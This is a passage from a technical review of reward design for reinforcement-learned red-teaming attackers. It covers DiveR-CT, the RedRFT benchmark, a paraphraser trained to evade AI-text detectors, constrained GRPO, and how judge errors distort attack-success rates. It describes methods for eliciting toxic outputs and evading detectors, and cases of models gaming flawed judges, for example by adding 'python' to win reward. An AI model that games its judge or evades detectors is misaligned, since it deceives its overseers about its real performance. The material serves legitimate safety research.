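| Fixed weights | weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.559 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT | threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.964 | 0.123 |
| Fixed weights | weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.767 | 0.083 |
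| DiveR-CT | threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.969 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT found more varied attacks than training with fixed weights did at every level of success. Its success rate also varied less across three random seeds, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 to 5.5 points for the fixed weights.

The success rates nearly equal the thresholds, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this, because an average score doesn't determine the share of replies above 0.5. The close match suggests that this judge scores most replies near one extreme or the other. If a judge often gave middling scores, a developer couldn't infer the success rate from the threshold.

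### How much of the gain comes from the constraint

DiveR-CT also changed the novelty term, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints. Hong and colleagues score a prompt's semantic novelty by its average similarity to all the attacker's earlier prompts. After 100,000 prompts, one more copy of an unusual prompt moves that average by at most 0.00002, so the attacker can keep earning the bonus by repeating it. DiveR-CT compares each prompt with only the 16 most similar earlier ones, so the bonus is close to its minimum after 16 near-copies.

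Two further runs separate the changes. The first kept the constraints, with a threshold of 0.7, but compared each prompt with the whole history, as the older method does. Its success rate was 69.2%, the same as that of the fixed-weight run, and it scored 0.896 for variety of wording and 0.117 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.559 and 0.084. At this level of success, then, most of the gain came from the constraints. (A second measure of wording, based on overlapping word sequences, slightly favoured the fixed weights, at 0.802 against 0.792.)

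The second run added the new novelty term to the fixed-weight method and left the weight on harmfulness at 0.4. The success rate fell from 69.2% to 48.1%. The new term had changed how much reward the attacker could get from novelty, so the old weight no longer balanced harmfulness against novelty in the same way. Under DiveR-CT, the success rate stayed between 68.2% and 69.2% whether the novelty term used one neighbour, sixteen or the whole history, because the multiplier adjusted to compensate. This is the clearest evidence in the paper for adaptive weights. A developer who changes one term of a fixed-weight reward may have to retune all the others.

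Constraining gibberish made much less difference. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded readable text with a fixed weight again, the success rate was 68.1% instead of 68.6%, and all four measures of variety were slightly lower. The largest difference, 0.834 against 0.811 on the word-sequence measure, is about the size of the standard errors. An adaptive weight probably had little to improve, since attackers can easily satisfy a gibberish detector.

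### Other judges and stronger targets

An attacker that maximises a judge's score tends to learn the judge's quirks, and a threshold should reduce the incentive to do so. To test this, Zhao and colleagues rescored the prompts from all runs with a second toxicity classifier that was not used in training. The attacker trained for harmfulness alone lost the most success under the second classifier. For the other two methods, the loss was larger in runs that aimed for higher success, and at the lowest of the three levels success rose. DiveR-CT kept more of its success than the fixed-weight method at every level. The paper's main text and appendix name different models as the second classifier, so it isn't clear which one produced these results.

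DiveR-CT also kept its advantage in variety when Llama Guard 2, a newer safety classifier, replaced the original training judge. At roughly equal success rates, it scored 0.110 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.070 for the fixed weights.

The main experiments used a small target based on GPT-2. DiveR-CT could also reach a chosen level of toxicity, with more variety, against the chat models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, where the default fixed weights did badly. Zhao and colleagues did not retune the fixed weight for these targets, so the test shows that the default weight doesn't carry over, but another fixed weight might work.

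In the published examples against the chat models, the judge gave several plain refusals toxicity scores between 64% and 83%, and it scored some harmless banter above 90%. This raises a more serious doubt, because part of the measured success must come from the judge's mistakes. A multiplier makes this kind of error worse in one respect, because if a target rarely produces anything toxic, the weight on toxicity keeps rising until the attacker satisfies the limit, even if it does so with harmless replies that the judge scores as toxic.

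### Swings in the multiplier

During DiveR-CT's training, the average toxicity and its multiplier rose and fell repeatedly, with the multiplier lagging slightly behind. Stricter thresholds produced higher multipliers on average. Zhao and colleagues think these oscillations helped, because the multiplier fell whenever the attacker met the threshold, so the attacker could look for new topics, and when the multiplier rose again the attacker had to elicit toxic replies on those topics.

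This benefit depends on what the developer keeps. Zhao and colleagues wanted the prompts that the attacker wrote during training, so only the average over the whole run mattered. A developer who wants the attacker itself gets the version that exists when training stops. If the constraint is a floor on fidelity and training stops at a low point in the oscillation, that version will be less faithful than the floor requires.

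Zheng and colleagues found the additive update very sensitive to its step size, with severe swings when the step was badly chosen. They replaced it with a loss that depends only on whether the attacker has broken the limit:

loss = −*y* log *λ* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *λ*)

Here *y* is 1 if the average cost exceeds the limit, and the loss pushes *λ* up. Otherwise *y* is 0, and the loss pushes *λ* down. The downward push is weak when *λ* is near 0, and the upward push is weak when it is near 1. In their tests, the multiplier moved more smoothly under this rule, and the attacker wrote less gibberish while its toxicity stayed high.

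The smooth rule has two drawbacks. Its logarithms are defined only for *λ* between 0 and 1, so the weight can never reach the 1.4 that the tougher film-review classifier requires. Its average loss is also smallest when *λ* equals the share of updates in which the attacker breaks the limit, so the weight stays at 0.8 only if the attacker keeps breaking the limit, even slightly, in about 80% of updates. Under the additive rule, the weight can stay at 0.8 while the attacker is exactly at the limit.

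### Attackers compared in one codebase

Small differences in code can greatly change the results of reinforcement learning, so Zheng and colleagues rebuilt five published attackers on the same version of PPO for their benchmark, RedRFT. The attacker was always GPT-2 and could write at most ten tokens. The targets were GPT-2, which had to continue film reviews, and a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. They ran each configuration with three random seeds.

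In the benchmark, methods with a constraint balanced toxicity and readability better than those without. But the benchmark's version of DiveR-CT constrains only gibberish, with a limit of 0.1, and maximises toxicity. It omits the original's most interesting idea, a threshold on harmfulness, so the results support adaptive weights for readability but don't test that threshold.

The comparison between DiveR-CT and the fixed-weight method also does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the two again use different novelty terms. When Zheng and colleagues kept DiveR-CT's constraint but replaced its novelty term, the combined score for toxicity and diversity rose by a large margin on the film reviews but not on the instructions. The choice of novelty term may matter as much as the constraint. None of the five published methods had a combined score above 0.5.

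Another experiment removed two restraints on the attacker, the KL penalty and low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Removing both lowered the fixed-weight method's score considerably, but removing only the KL penalty made almost no difference. This suggests that low-rank adaptation provided most of the benefit, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that both are necessary. The KL penalty's weight was only 0.001, too small to restrain an attacker whose reward varies by anywhere near 1.

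### A floor on fidelity to a given text

DiveR-CT and RedRFT constrain toxicity and fluency but not fidelity to a given meaning, since their attackers have no original text to preserve. Recent attackers that do have a text or goal to follow mostly use fixed rules, such as Chen and colleagues' similarity weight or Bullwinkel and colleagues' graded gates.

The paraphrasing attacker in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its target is a classifier that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text, and an attack succeeds if the classifier labels a machine-written text as human-written. Fidelity is the BERTScore between the original and the rewrite. It uses a language model to represent each token in its context, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, and averages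 the similarities. The constraint requires an average of at least 0.85.

The method normalises harmfulness and fidelity separately within each group of rewrites, and combines them as

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ(harmfulness) + *λA*ᵢ(fidelity)

After each attacker update, the additive rule adjusts *λ* according to how far the average BERTScore is from 0.85. Training also includes a KL penalty.

| Training | Average fidelity | Success |
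|---|---|---|
| None (plain paraphrasing) | 0.854 | 3.0% |
| Harmfulness only | 0.798 | 89.5% |
| Fixed weight, 0.1 | 0.805 | 91.3% |
| Fixed weight, 0.3 | 0.834 | 76.8% |
| Fixed weight, 0.5 | 0.837 | 34.7% |
| Adaptive weight, floor of 0.85 | 0.857 | 72.5% |
| Fidelity only | 0.993 | 0.8% |

None of the three fixed weights reached the floor. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 cut success by more than half and improved fidelity by only 0.003. The adaptive weight did better than the fixed weight of 0.5 on both measures. Compared with 0.3, it raised fidelity by 0.023 and lowered success by about four points.

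In theory, a fixed weight could do as well, because a policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes a fixed-weight reward whose weight equals the final multiplier. The poor result at 0.5 was therefore probably due to the course of training in that run rather than the trade-off set by the weight. A finer search might have found a better weight, but the adaptive method made that search unnecessary.

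A second experiment used a different target classifier and different training texts. The adaptive attacker averaged 0.850 for fidelity and succeeded 95.2% of the time. The attacker trained on harmfulness alone averaged 0.775 and succeeded 98.3% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the only fixed weight tested, the attacker averaged 0.783 and succeeded 97.1% of the time. Keeping to the floor lowered the success rate by about three percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment. The floor was also easier to meet from the starting point, because plain paraphrasing already scored 0.877 for fidelity on these texts.

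The multiplier is used only during training, so nothing forces the attacker to meet the floor on new kinds of text. Even so, the attacker from the first experiment averaged 0.854 and 0.878 on two collections it had not trained on.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully test whether two texts mean the same thing, and they call for human assessment and stronger constraints on meaning. Changing "indoors" to "outdoors", for example, may barely lower the score. The multiplier enforces only the score, so an attacker under pressure to raise it may copy more of the original's wording instead of preserving its meaning. The reported averages also don't show how often a single attack both succeeds and meets the constraint.

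An adaptive weight does not help with a group whose rewrites have all drifted equally far, because *λ* multiplies a fidelity advantage of 0. *λ* still rises because the average BERTScore violates the constraint, but the increase affects the attacker's training only in groups where some rewrites are more faithful than others.

### Several constraints under group normalisation

Wang and colleagues normalise the two scores before adding them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain why this order matters for multipliers. If the method first adds the scores and then normalises the total, it divides every term by the standard deviation of the total, *σ*ₛ. A term with multiplier *λ*ₖ and standard deviation *σ*ₖ then has an effective weight of

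*λ*ₖ*σ*ₖ / *σ*ₛ

Because *σ*ₛ depends on all the multipliers, changing one changes the effective weight of every term. The table gives an example with three uncorrelated terms, in which the multiplier for readability rises from 1 to 5 and the other weights stay at 1.

| Term | Standard deviation | Effective weight before | Effective weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
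| Fidelity | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The effective weight on fidelity falls by almost two-thirds, although its multiplier hasn't changed. If fidelity then drops below its floor, its multiplier has to rise to compensate, which disturbs the other terms. An effective weight also changes with the spread of its own term. Suppose a constraint limits the share of attempts that break a rule. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half of them break it and 0.1 when 1% do, so the same multiplier gives a fifth of the effective weight in the second case if *σ*ₛ stays the same.

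Normalising each term separately, as *GDPO* does, avoids both problems because each term's effective weight is then its multiplier. Girgis and colleagues also scale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward add up to 1. Raising one weight still lowers the others, but only by a known amount.

They tested both orders on tasks that involve no attacks. In the first task, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. When the method added the scores before normalising them, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training, even with small multipliers, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. When it normalised the scores separately before adding them, the violation rates rose to about the limit and the agent did better.

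A likely reason is that in many groups every attempt reached the goal or none did, so only the penalties varied and even a tiny one had its full effect. In a separate test with fixed weights, a weight of 0.01 on lava made the agent avoid it almost entirely when the method added the scores first. Against a target that refuses nearly everything, a small multiplier could likewise make an attacker far more cautious than the floor requires.

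The second task was to plan a car's path. The main reward was for progress and comfort, and the constraints required the car to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction 99% of the time. The overall test score multiplies compliance with the rules by a weighted average of the other measures, so one broken rule reduces a scene's score to zero.

| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
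|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Hard gate (the test score itself as reward) | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers, scores added first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, scores normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Multipliers with PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training with the hard gate made the model worse than before, even though the gate rewarded exactly what the test measured. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gate removing all learning signal whenever an attempt breaks a rule. A multiplier still gives such an attempt partial credit, which suggests that an attacker that rarely passes a strict fidelity gate might also learn more from an adaptive constraint. However, the best version with multipliers stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time on the real test scenes, short of the required 99%.

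The third task, like DiveR-CT, makes the obvious goal a constraint. Language models solved school mathematics problems and were rewarded mainly for short answers, subject to constraints on correctness and answer format. Without the correctness constraint, a model could get a higher reward by giving short wrong answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Correctness required in training | Fixed weights (GDPO) | Multipliers, scores added first | Multipliers, scores normalised first | Multipliers with PPO |
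|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Separate normalisation again helped at every size. PPO, which trains an extra model to estimate expected reward and so doesn't rely on groups, did slightly better with the largest model and much worse with the smaller two. The models met the correctness limits on the training problems, but with separate normalisation they fell 4 to 10 points short on the test problems. An attacker that meets its fidelity floor during training could also fall short on new texts, so it is sensible to set the floor somewhat higher than the fidelity the developer needs.

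### Choosing a limit the attacker can meet

If no policy can satisfy a limit, the multiplier keeps rising throughout training. For example, if the fidelity floor is 0.95, the attacker can't exceed 0.9 and the step size is 0.2, *λ* grows by at least 0.01 per update. Eventually the fidelity term outweighs everything else, and the attacker stops learning what makes the target fail. Girgis and colleagues warn that a single impossible constraint can also halt progress on the others, and they set lower correctness limits for their smaller models to avoid this. They suggest tightening limits gradually during training, but have not tested it.

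For an attacker that rewrites a given text, the starting model's fidelity score can help determine where to set the floor. In the first experiment of Wang and colleagues, plain paraphrasing averaged 0.854, just above the floor of 0.85. The attacker therefore already satisfied the constraint when training began, and had to learn to produce more harmful rewrites while preserving that fidelity.

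## The same three behaviours under each rule

An attacker can meet a required minimum for average fidelity without producing a single attack that is both harmful and faithful enough. The invented example below shows how this happens and how the other rules would rank the same attacks. Suppose an attacker that rewords texts can behave in only three ways.

| Behaviour | Harmfulness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
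| A, which replaces the meaning | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B, which bends the meaning | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C, which barely changes the text | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Joint success requires at least 0.4 on both scores, so only B succeeds.

A weighted sum puts weight *w* on harmfulness and 1 − *w* on fidelity, so A earns 0.1 + 0.8*w*, B earns 0.45 + 0.05*w* and C earns 0.9 − 0.8*w*. A beats B when *w* is above 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. C beats B when *w* is below 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53. These ranges overlap, so at least one of A and C beats B at every weight.

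| Rule | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.58 | C |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.50 | A and C |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 | A |
| Hard gate at a fidelity of 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | B |
| Product of the scores | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.09 | B |

B earns the most of the three under both the gate and the product, although a behaviour with a harmfulness of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.3 would earn more than B under the product.

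### The frontier and its inward curves

A behaviour is on the Pareto front, the frontier of best trade-offs, if no alternative is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A, B and C are all on it. On a chart with harmfulness along the bottom and fidelity up the side, using a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right-hand corner until it touches a point, with the weight setting the ruler's angle. The ruler always touches A or C first, because B lies just inside the straight line between them. A's two scores add up to 1, as do C's, while B's add up to 0.95. If B's fidelity were 0.51, B would lie outside the line and have the highest weighted sum at some weights.

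Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, state the general rule that no linear weighting favours a solution where the frontier curves inwards. The problem also arises when the options are continuous, as an example in *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows. The task is to minimise cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit, for angles from 0° to 90°. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°. If a weighted penalty on sin *x* replaces the limit, every weight below 1 gives 90°, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives 0°, which is far stricter than necessary.

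Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. At a weight of 1 the average was 54%, and at the next weight up it was 75% or more. An adaptive multiplier reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so this experiment is evidence that weights are hard to tune, not that none would work.

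Rules that are not weighted sums can select behaviours on the inward-curving parts of the frontier. The Chebyshev rule, for example, picks the behaviour whose larger shortfall from the ideal scores is smallest. With an ideal of 1 on both scores and equal weights, the larger shortfall is 0.55 for B and 0.9 for A and C, so the rule picks B. But a rule that ranks behaviours correctly can still do badly in training. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested both kinds of rule on a task with an inward-curving frontier, where an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Eleven weightings of the linear rule failed to recover the frontier. The Chebyshev rule also left gaps, because training lost some of the solutions it had found.

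### Mixing behaviours

An attacker samples its text at random, so it can use A for some attempts and C for others. An equal mix averages 0.5 for both harmfulness and fidelity. B has the same harmfulness but a fidelity of only 0.45, so it is no longer on the frontier when mixtures are allowed.

The main defence of weighted sums is that every point on the frontier of achievable averages can be reached with some weight. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this holds for a standard class of problems because the set of achievable averages is convex. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise finds that linear weights recover all the best trade-offs when policies may randomise. The defence is correct about averages, but it doesn't help when a single attempt must be both faithful and harmful, since half the attempts in the equal mix are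 unfaithful and the other half are harmless.

A floor on average fidelity has the same weakness. If a share *p* of attempts uses A and the rest use C, average fidelity is 0.9 − 0.8*p* and average harmfulness is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. With a floor of 0.45, *p* can be at most 0.5625, so the best policy uses A for that share of attempts and has an average harmfulness of 0.55. B alone also meets the floor, but its harmfulness is only 0.5, so the attacker learns the mix even though none of the attempts in it succeeds jointly.

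At any floor between 0.1 and 0.9, the best policy is some mix of A and C, so raising the floor within that range doesn't make the policy include B. At a floor of 0.86, the best policy is 5% A and 95% C, with an average harmfulness of 0.14 and still no joint success.

Ramirez and colleagues say that a constraint can reach every point on the frontier, including those that a weighted sum misses. That holds here if the attacker has to use the same behaviour on every text. Under a floor of 0.45 only B and C qualify, and the attacker picks B because it is more harmful. Making the attacker deterministic does not force it to use one behaviour throughout. It could still use A on some texts and C on others, because the floor applies to the average over the whole batch.

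The mix of A and C is also hard to train. In the penalty form *h* − *λ*(1 − *f*), the multiplier *λ* that goes with the best mix is 1. At that value, A, C and every mix of the two earn the same reward, so training with *λ* fixed at 1 doesn't push the attacker towards 56.25%. Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that this is typical of constrained problems whose best policy has to randomise. The correct multiplier leaves many policies tied, and most of them don't solve the original problem.

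His remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier, and faster than the policy changes. In his simulation with two actions, the multiplier and the policy both oscillated at first, and only the slower one settled. When the multiplier was slower, as in nearly all the papers he knew of, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. An attacker trained that way could alternate between long spells of A and long spells of C.

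### Averages, frequencies and single attempts

The product of the scores selects B only if the developer multiplies the scores for each attempt and then averages the results. The equal mix of A and C then earns 0.09, compared with 0.225 for B. If the developer instead averages each score over the batch and then multiplies the averages, the mix earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and beats B. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, so it is easy to overlook. *AETDICE* (2026) treats the two orders as separate objectives because they can favour different behaviours.

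The right order depends on how people will use the results. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) illustrates this with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average journey time matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to judge each journey separately. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an extreme case in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has zero value in every episode. Like the commuter who is fined, a developer collecting attacks to repair a target has to judge each one separately, because a harmless attack doesn't make an unfaithful one useful.

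In a conversation, the same choice arises between turns. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes scoring each time step from scoring the whole run. Suppose one turn scores like C and the next like A. Averaging each score over the conversation and then multiplying gives 0.25, while multiplying within each turn and then averaging gives 0.09. A developer who averages first may therefore reward an attacker for being faithful in one turn and harmful in another.

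A limit on fidelity can likewise apply to an average, to a frequency or to every attempt. To limit a frequency, the developer replaces the fidelity score with a cost of 1 when fidelity is below 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of unfaithful attempts, so an ordinary multiplier can enforce the limit. Girgis and colleagues used such costs in their driving and grid tasks because the threshold then directly sets how often the agent may break a rule.

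With an allowance of 5%, the attacker can use A in at most 5% of attempts. It does best to use B for the rest, because B is the more harmful of the two behaviours that pass.

| Limit on fidelity | Best policy | Average harmfulness | Average fidelity | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.45 | 56.25% A, 43.75% C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Average of at least 0.86 | 5% A, 95% C | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0% |
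| Below 0.4 in at most 5% of attempts | 5% A, 95% B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 95% |
| At least 0.4 in every attempt | 100% B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 100% |

The policy that succeeds 95% of the time has an average fidelity of 0.43, so it would fall below the floor of 0.45, which the useless mix of A and C meets.

The change of score also makes the fixed penalty work. If the reward drops by *μ* whenever fidelity is below 0.4, the rewards are 0.9 − *μ* for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. Any *μ* above 0.4 makes B the best choice. The weighted sums failed because they used the raw fidelity score, which gives C a large reward for fidelity far above what the developer needs.

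A strict enough limit on an average also limits frequency, although the two kinds of limit are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Each attempt with a fidelity below 0.4 adds more than 0.6 to the total infidelity, so if average infidelity is at most 0.03, fewer than 5% of attempts can have a fidelity that low. But this requires an average fidelity of at least 0.97, which none of the three behaviours can reach.

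*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how widely outcomes can vary between episodes when only the average is limited. At each step, its agent either stops or takes an action that brings one unit of reward and one of damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. If only average damage must not exceed 5, the optimal policy in the paper continues with a probability of 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but the random one does no damage in 17% of episodes and more than 5 units in 33%.

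The unit a frequency applies to also matters. If 5% of turns are unfaithful, independently of one another, then 23% of five-turn conversations contain at least one unfaithful turn. The probability in a safety guarantee may refer to training runs rather than attempts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a limit on average cost that holds with high probability over the randomness of training. An equivalent guarantee for an attacker would make it likely that training ends with an acceptable average, but would not determine how many attempts are unfaithful.

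Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for firm requirements, partly because a stated limit is easy to check. Loosening a limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning. This is a good reason to state a limit, but the limit must apply to the right quantity. In the example, a developer who checked only the average floor would find that the attacker had met it exactly.

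### Whether one reward can express a constraint

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis says that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. In a later paper, David Silver, Sutton and two others wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations are too limited. They miss the parts of the frontier that curve inward, and they can't express a strict order of priority, such as fidelity first and harmfulness only to break ties.

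Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They prove that if a ranking of policies depends on several average scores, one such reward can reproduce it only if some weighted sum of those scores gives the same ranking. No such reward can therefore reproduce the ranking set by "maximise average harmfulness subject to a floor on average fidelity", except in trivial cases such as a floor that every policy meets.

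Under the fidelity floor of 0.45, B ranks above A because A falls below it. If C replaces half the attempts in each case, the mix of A and C averages 0.5 for harmfulness and 0.5 for fidelity, and the mix of B and C averages 0.3 and 0.675. Both mixes meet the floor, so the one containing A now ranks higher because it is more harmful. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, because if B earns more than A, then half B and half C must earn more than half A and half C.

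Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a similar reversal to defend the hypothesis, or at least to show where it holds. They prove that a reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Under one of these, independence, mixing the same alternative into two options must not change which is better. Under another, continuity, if an option ranks between two others, some mix of those two must be exactly as good as it. The floor violates continuity too. The best mix of A and C sits exactly on the floor and ranks above B, but adding any more A violates the floor and puts the mix below B, so no mix is exactly as good as B.

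The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a preference that reverses in this way is reasonable. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also counts the reversal against scalar rewards. Bowling and colleagues conclude instead that a constraint on averages doesn't always meet their definition of a goal.

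For an attacker, the reversal looks like a defect in the constraint, because harmless attempts make unfaithful ones acceptable. This does not help a developer who wants joint success. A frequency limit is also a limit on an average, so it can produce the same reversal, but it caps the share of unfaithful attempts.

A developer can rank all policies by their rate of joint success without a constraint, by giving a reward of 1 to an attempt that passes both thresholds and 0 to any other. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Skalse and Abate, which concerns rankings based on the two averages. Their result matters to a developer who wants to limit an average, or to rank policies by a frequency limit when harmfulness is the main reward.

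*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no scalar Markov reward can express, such as taking different actions in two situations when it doesn't matter which action goes with which situation. Miura (2023) shows that a reward with several components can single out any set of deterministic policies, except in degenerate cases.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the attacker can already produce all three behaviours and only has to choose between them. In practice it has to discover B, and while B is rare, most groups of attempts don't include it. If a group contains only A and C, the product gives every attempt 0.09, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The gate gives C 0.1 and A 0, so the update moves the attacker towards harmless paraphrases. A reward that is best for choosing among known behaviours can therefore work poorly when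 the attacker still has to discover them.

The example also treats every score as exact. B passes the fidelity threshold by only 0.05, so a small error by the judge could make it lose its whole reward. If the judge wrongly passed A more than about 56% of the time, A would earn more than B under the gate even if B always passed.

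## Errors in judging harmfulness and fidelity

A gate or a constraint acts on the judge's fidelity score, which can be wrong. If the judge passes a rewrite that has lost its meaning, a gate grants the reward and a multiplier treats the limit as met. The harmfulness judge can make similar errors. A false pass credits an attempt that is not both harmful and faithful, and the false-pass rate is the share of such attempts that the judge credits. A false rejection withholds credit from an attempt that is both, and the false-rejection rate is the share of such attempts that the judge rejects.

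### Mistakes and learned exploits

A false pass is a mistake by the judge. It becomes an exploit when the attacker learns to produce the kind of text that causes it. One false pass isn't enough to tell whether this has happened, but a rising share of false passes during training points to an exploit. In the human check by Roth and colleagues, the gate's errors appeared only after the paraphraser had trained against it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), by contrast, trained models to write code against test suites that accepted some wrong programs. The amount of reward for wrong programs stayed flat throughout training, and the models still improved.

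Most of the controlled evidence comes from tasks where researchers know the right answer and can count the judge's errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on arithmetic with a perfect judge, then added one kind of error at a time. The errors were either systematic, meaning they depended on some feature of the model's text, or random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them.

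| Error added to the judge | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false rejections | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower, still improves |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls below the accuracy a perfect judge gives |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls |
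| Passes any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that models learned to avoid the judge's false rejections, one of them by answering in Chinese. False passes did lasting damage to accuracy, and the amount depended on what accompanied the rewarded word. Answers with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct arithmetic, and final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect judge. Answers with "python" contained imitation program code followed by a made-up result, so rewarding the word also rewarded not doing the sum, and final accuracy was 0.6%.

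The judge's initial error rate did not predict the damage to the model. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the judge made fewer false passes at the start when it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when it accepted them on both sides, but the one-sided errors left the model worse. Gupta and Joshi also conclude, from a survey of 58 studies, that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the judge makes it.

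An attacker that rewords film reviews is probably closer to the "python" case than to the "Certainly" case, because it can earn the reward by reversing a review's opinion instead of rewording it faithfully.

### False passes when true successes are rare

Even a judge that makes few errors can report mostly false successes if the target rarely fails. For example, if a judge marks 90% of true successes and 5% of failed attempts as successful, false successes will outnumber true ones on average when fewer than 53 of an attacker's 1,000 attempts truly succeed.

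| True successes | Credited correctly | Credited wrongly | False share of credited wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 98% |

With ten true successes, a judge that caught all of them would lower the share of passes that are false only from 85% to 83%. Cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.5% would instead lower that share from 85% to 35%.

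In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), one researcher read 1,040 replies from two chat models under attack and judged 48 of them (4.6%) harmful. The team then ran automatic judges on the same replies. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Judge | Successes missed | False wins added | Success rate by this judge | False share of wins |
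|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 31% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 78% |

OpenAI Moderation's success rate differs from the human figure by one percentage point, but more than three-quarters of the attacks it counts as successful are false positives. The rates are close because it misses nearly as many real successes as it wrongly adds. It scores the reply without the request, and for one of the two models, 32 of its 34 false positives were replies that the phrase search identified as refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. An attacker trained on that score could earn reward by provoking refusals that mention the danger.

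The judges also disagreed about which chat model was weaker. The human labels showed little difference, OpenAI Moderation found one model significantly more vulnerable, and the HarmBench classifier's results suggested that the other was more vulnerable. Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm rather than errors, and another reader might have labelled some replies differently. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) also treats automated red teaming as a problem of unreliable measurement, because the reported success rate can change substantially with the judge.

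### Weighing the two errors

Developers can usually trade one error for the other by moving a threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors of each kind do under group normalisation. Let *a* be the share of true successes that the judge passes, *b* the share of failures that it passes, and *s* the share of attempts that truly succeed. With rewards of 0 or 1, the mean reward is

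*q* = *as* + *b*(1 − *s*)

and the standard deviation is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). A true success earns *a* on average and a failure earns *b*, so in a large group their average advantages differ by

gap = (*a* − *b*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

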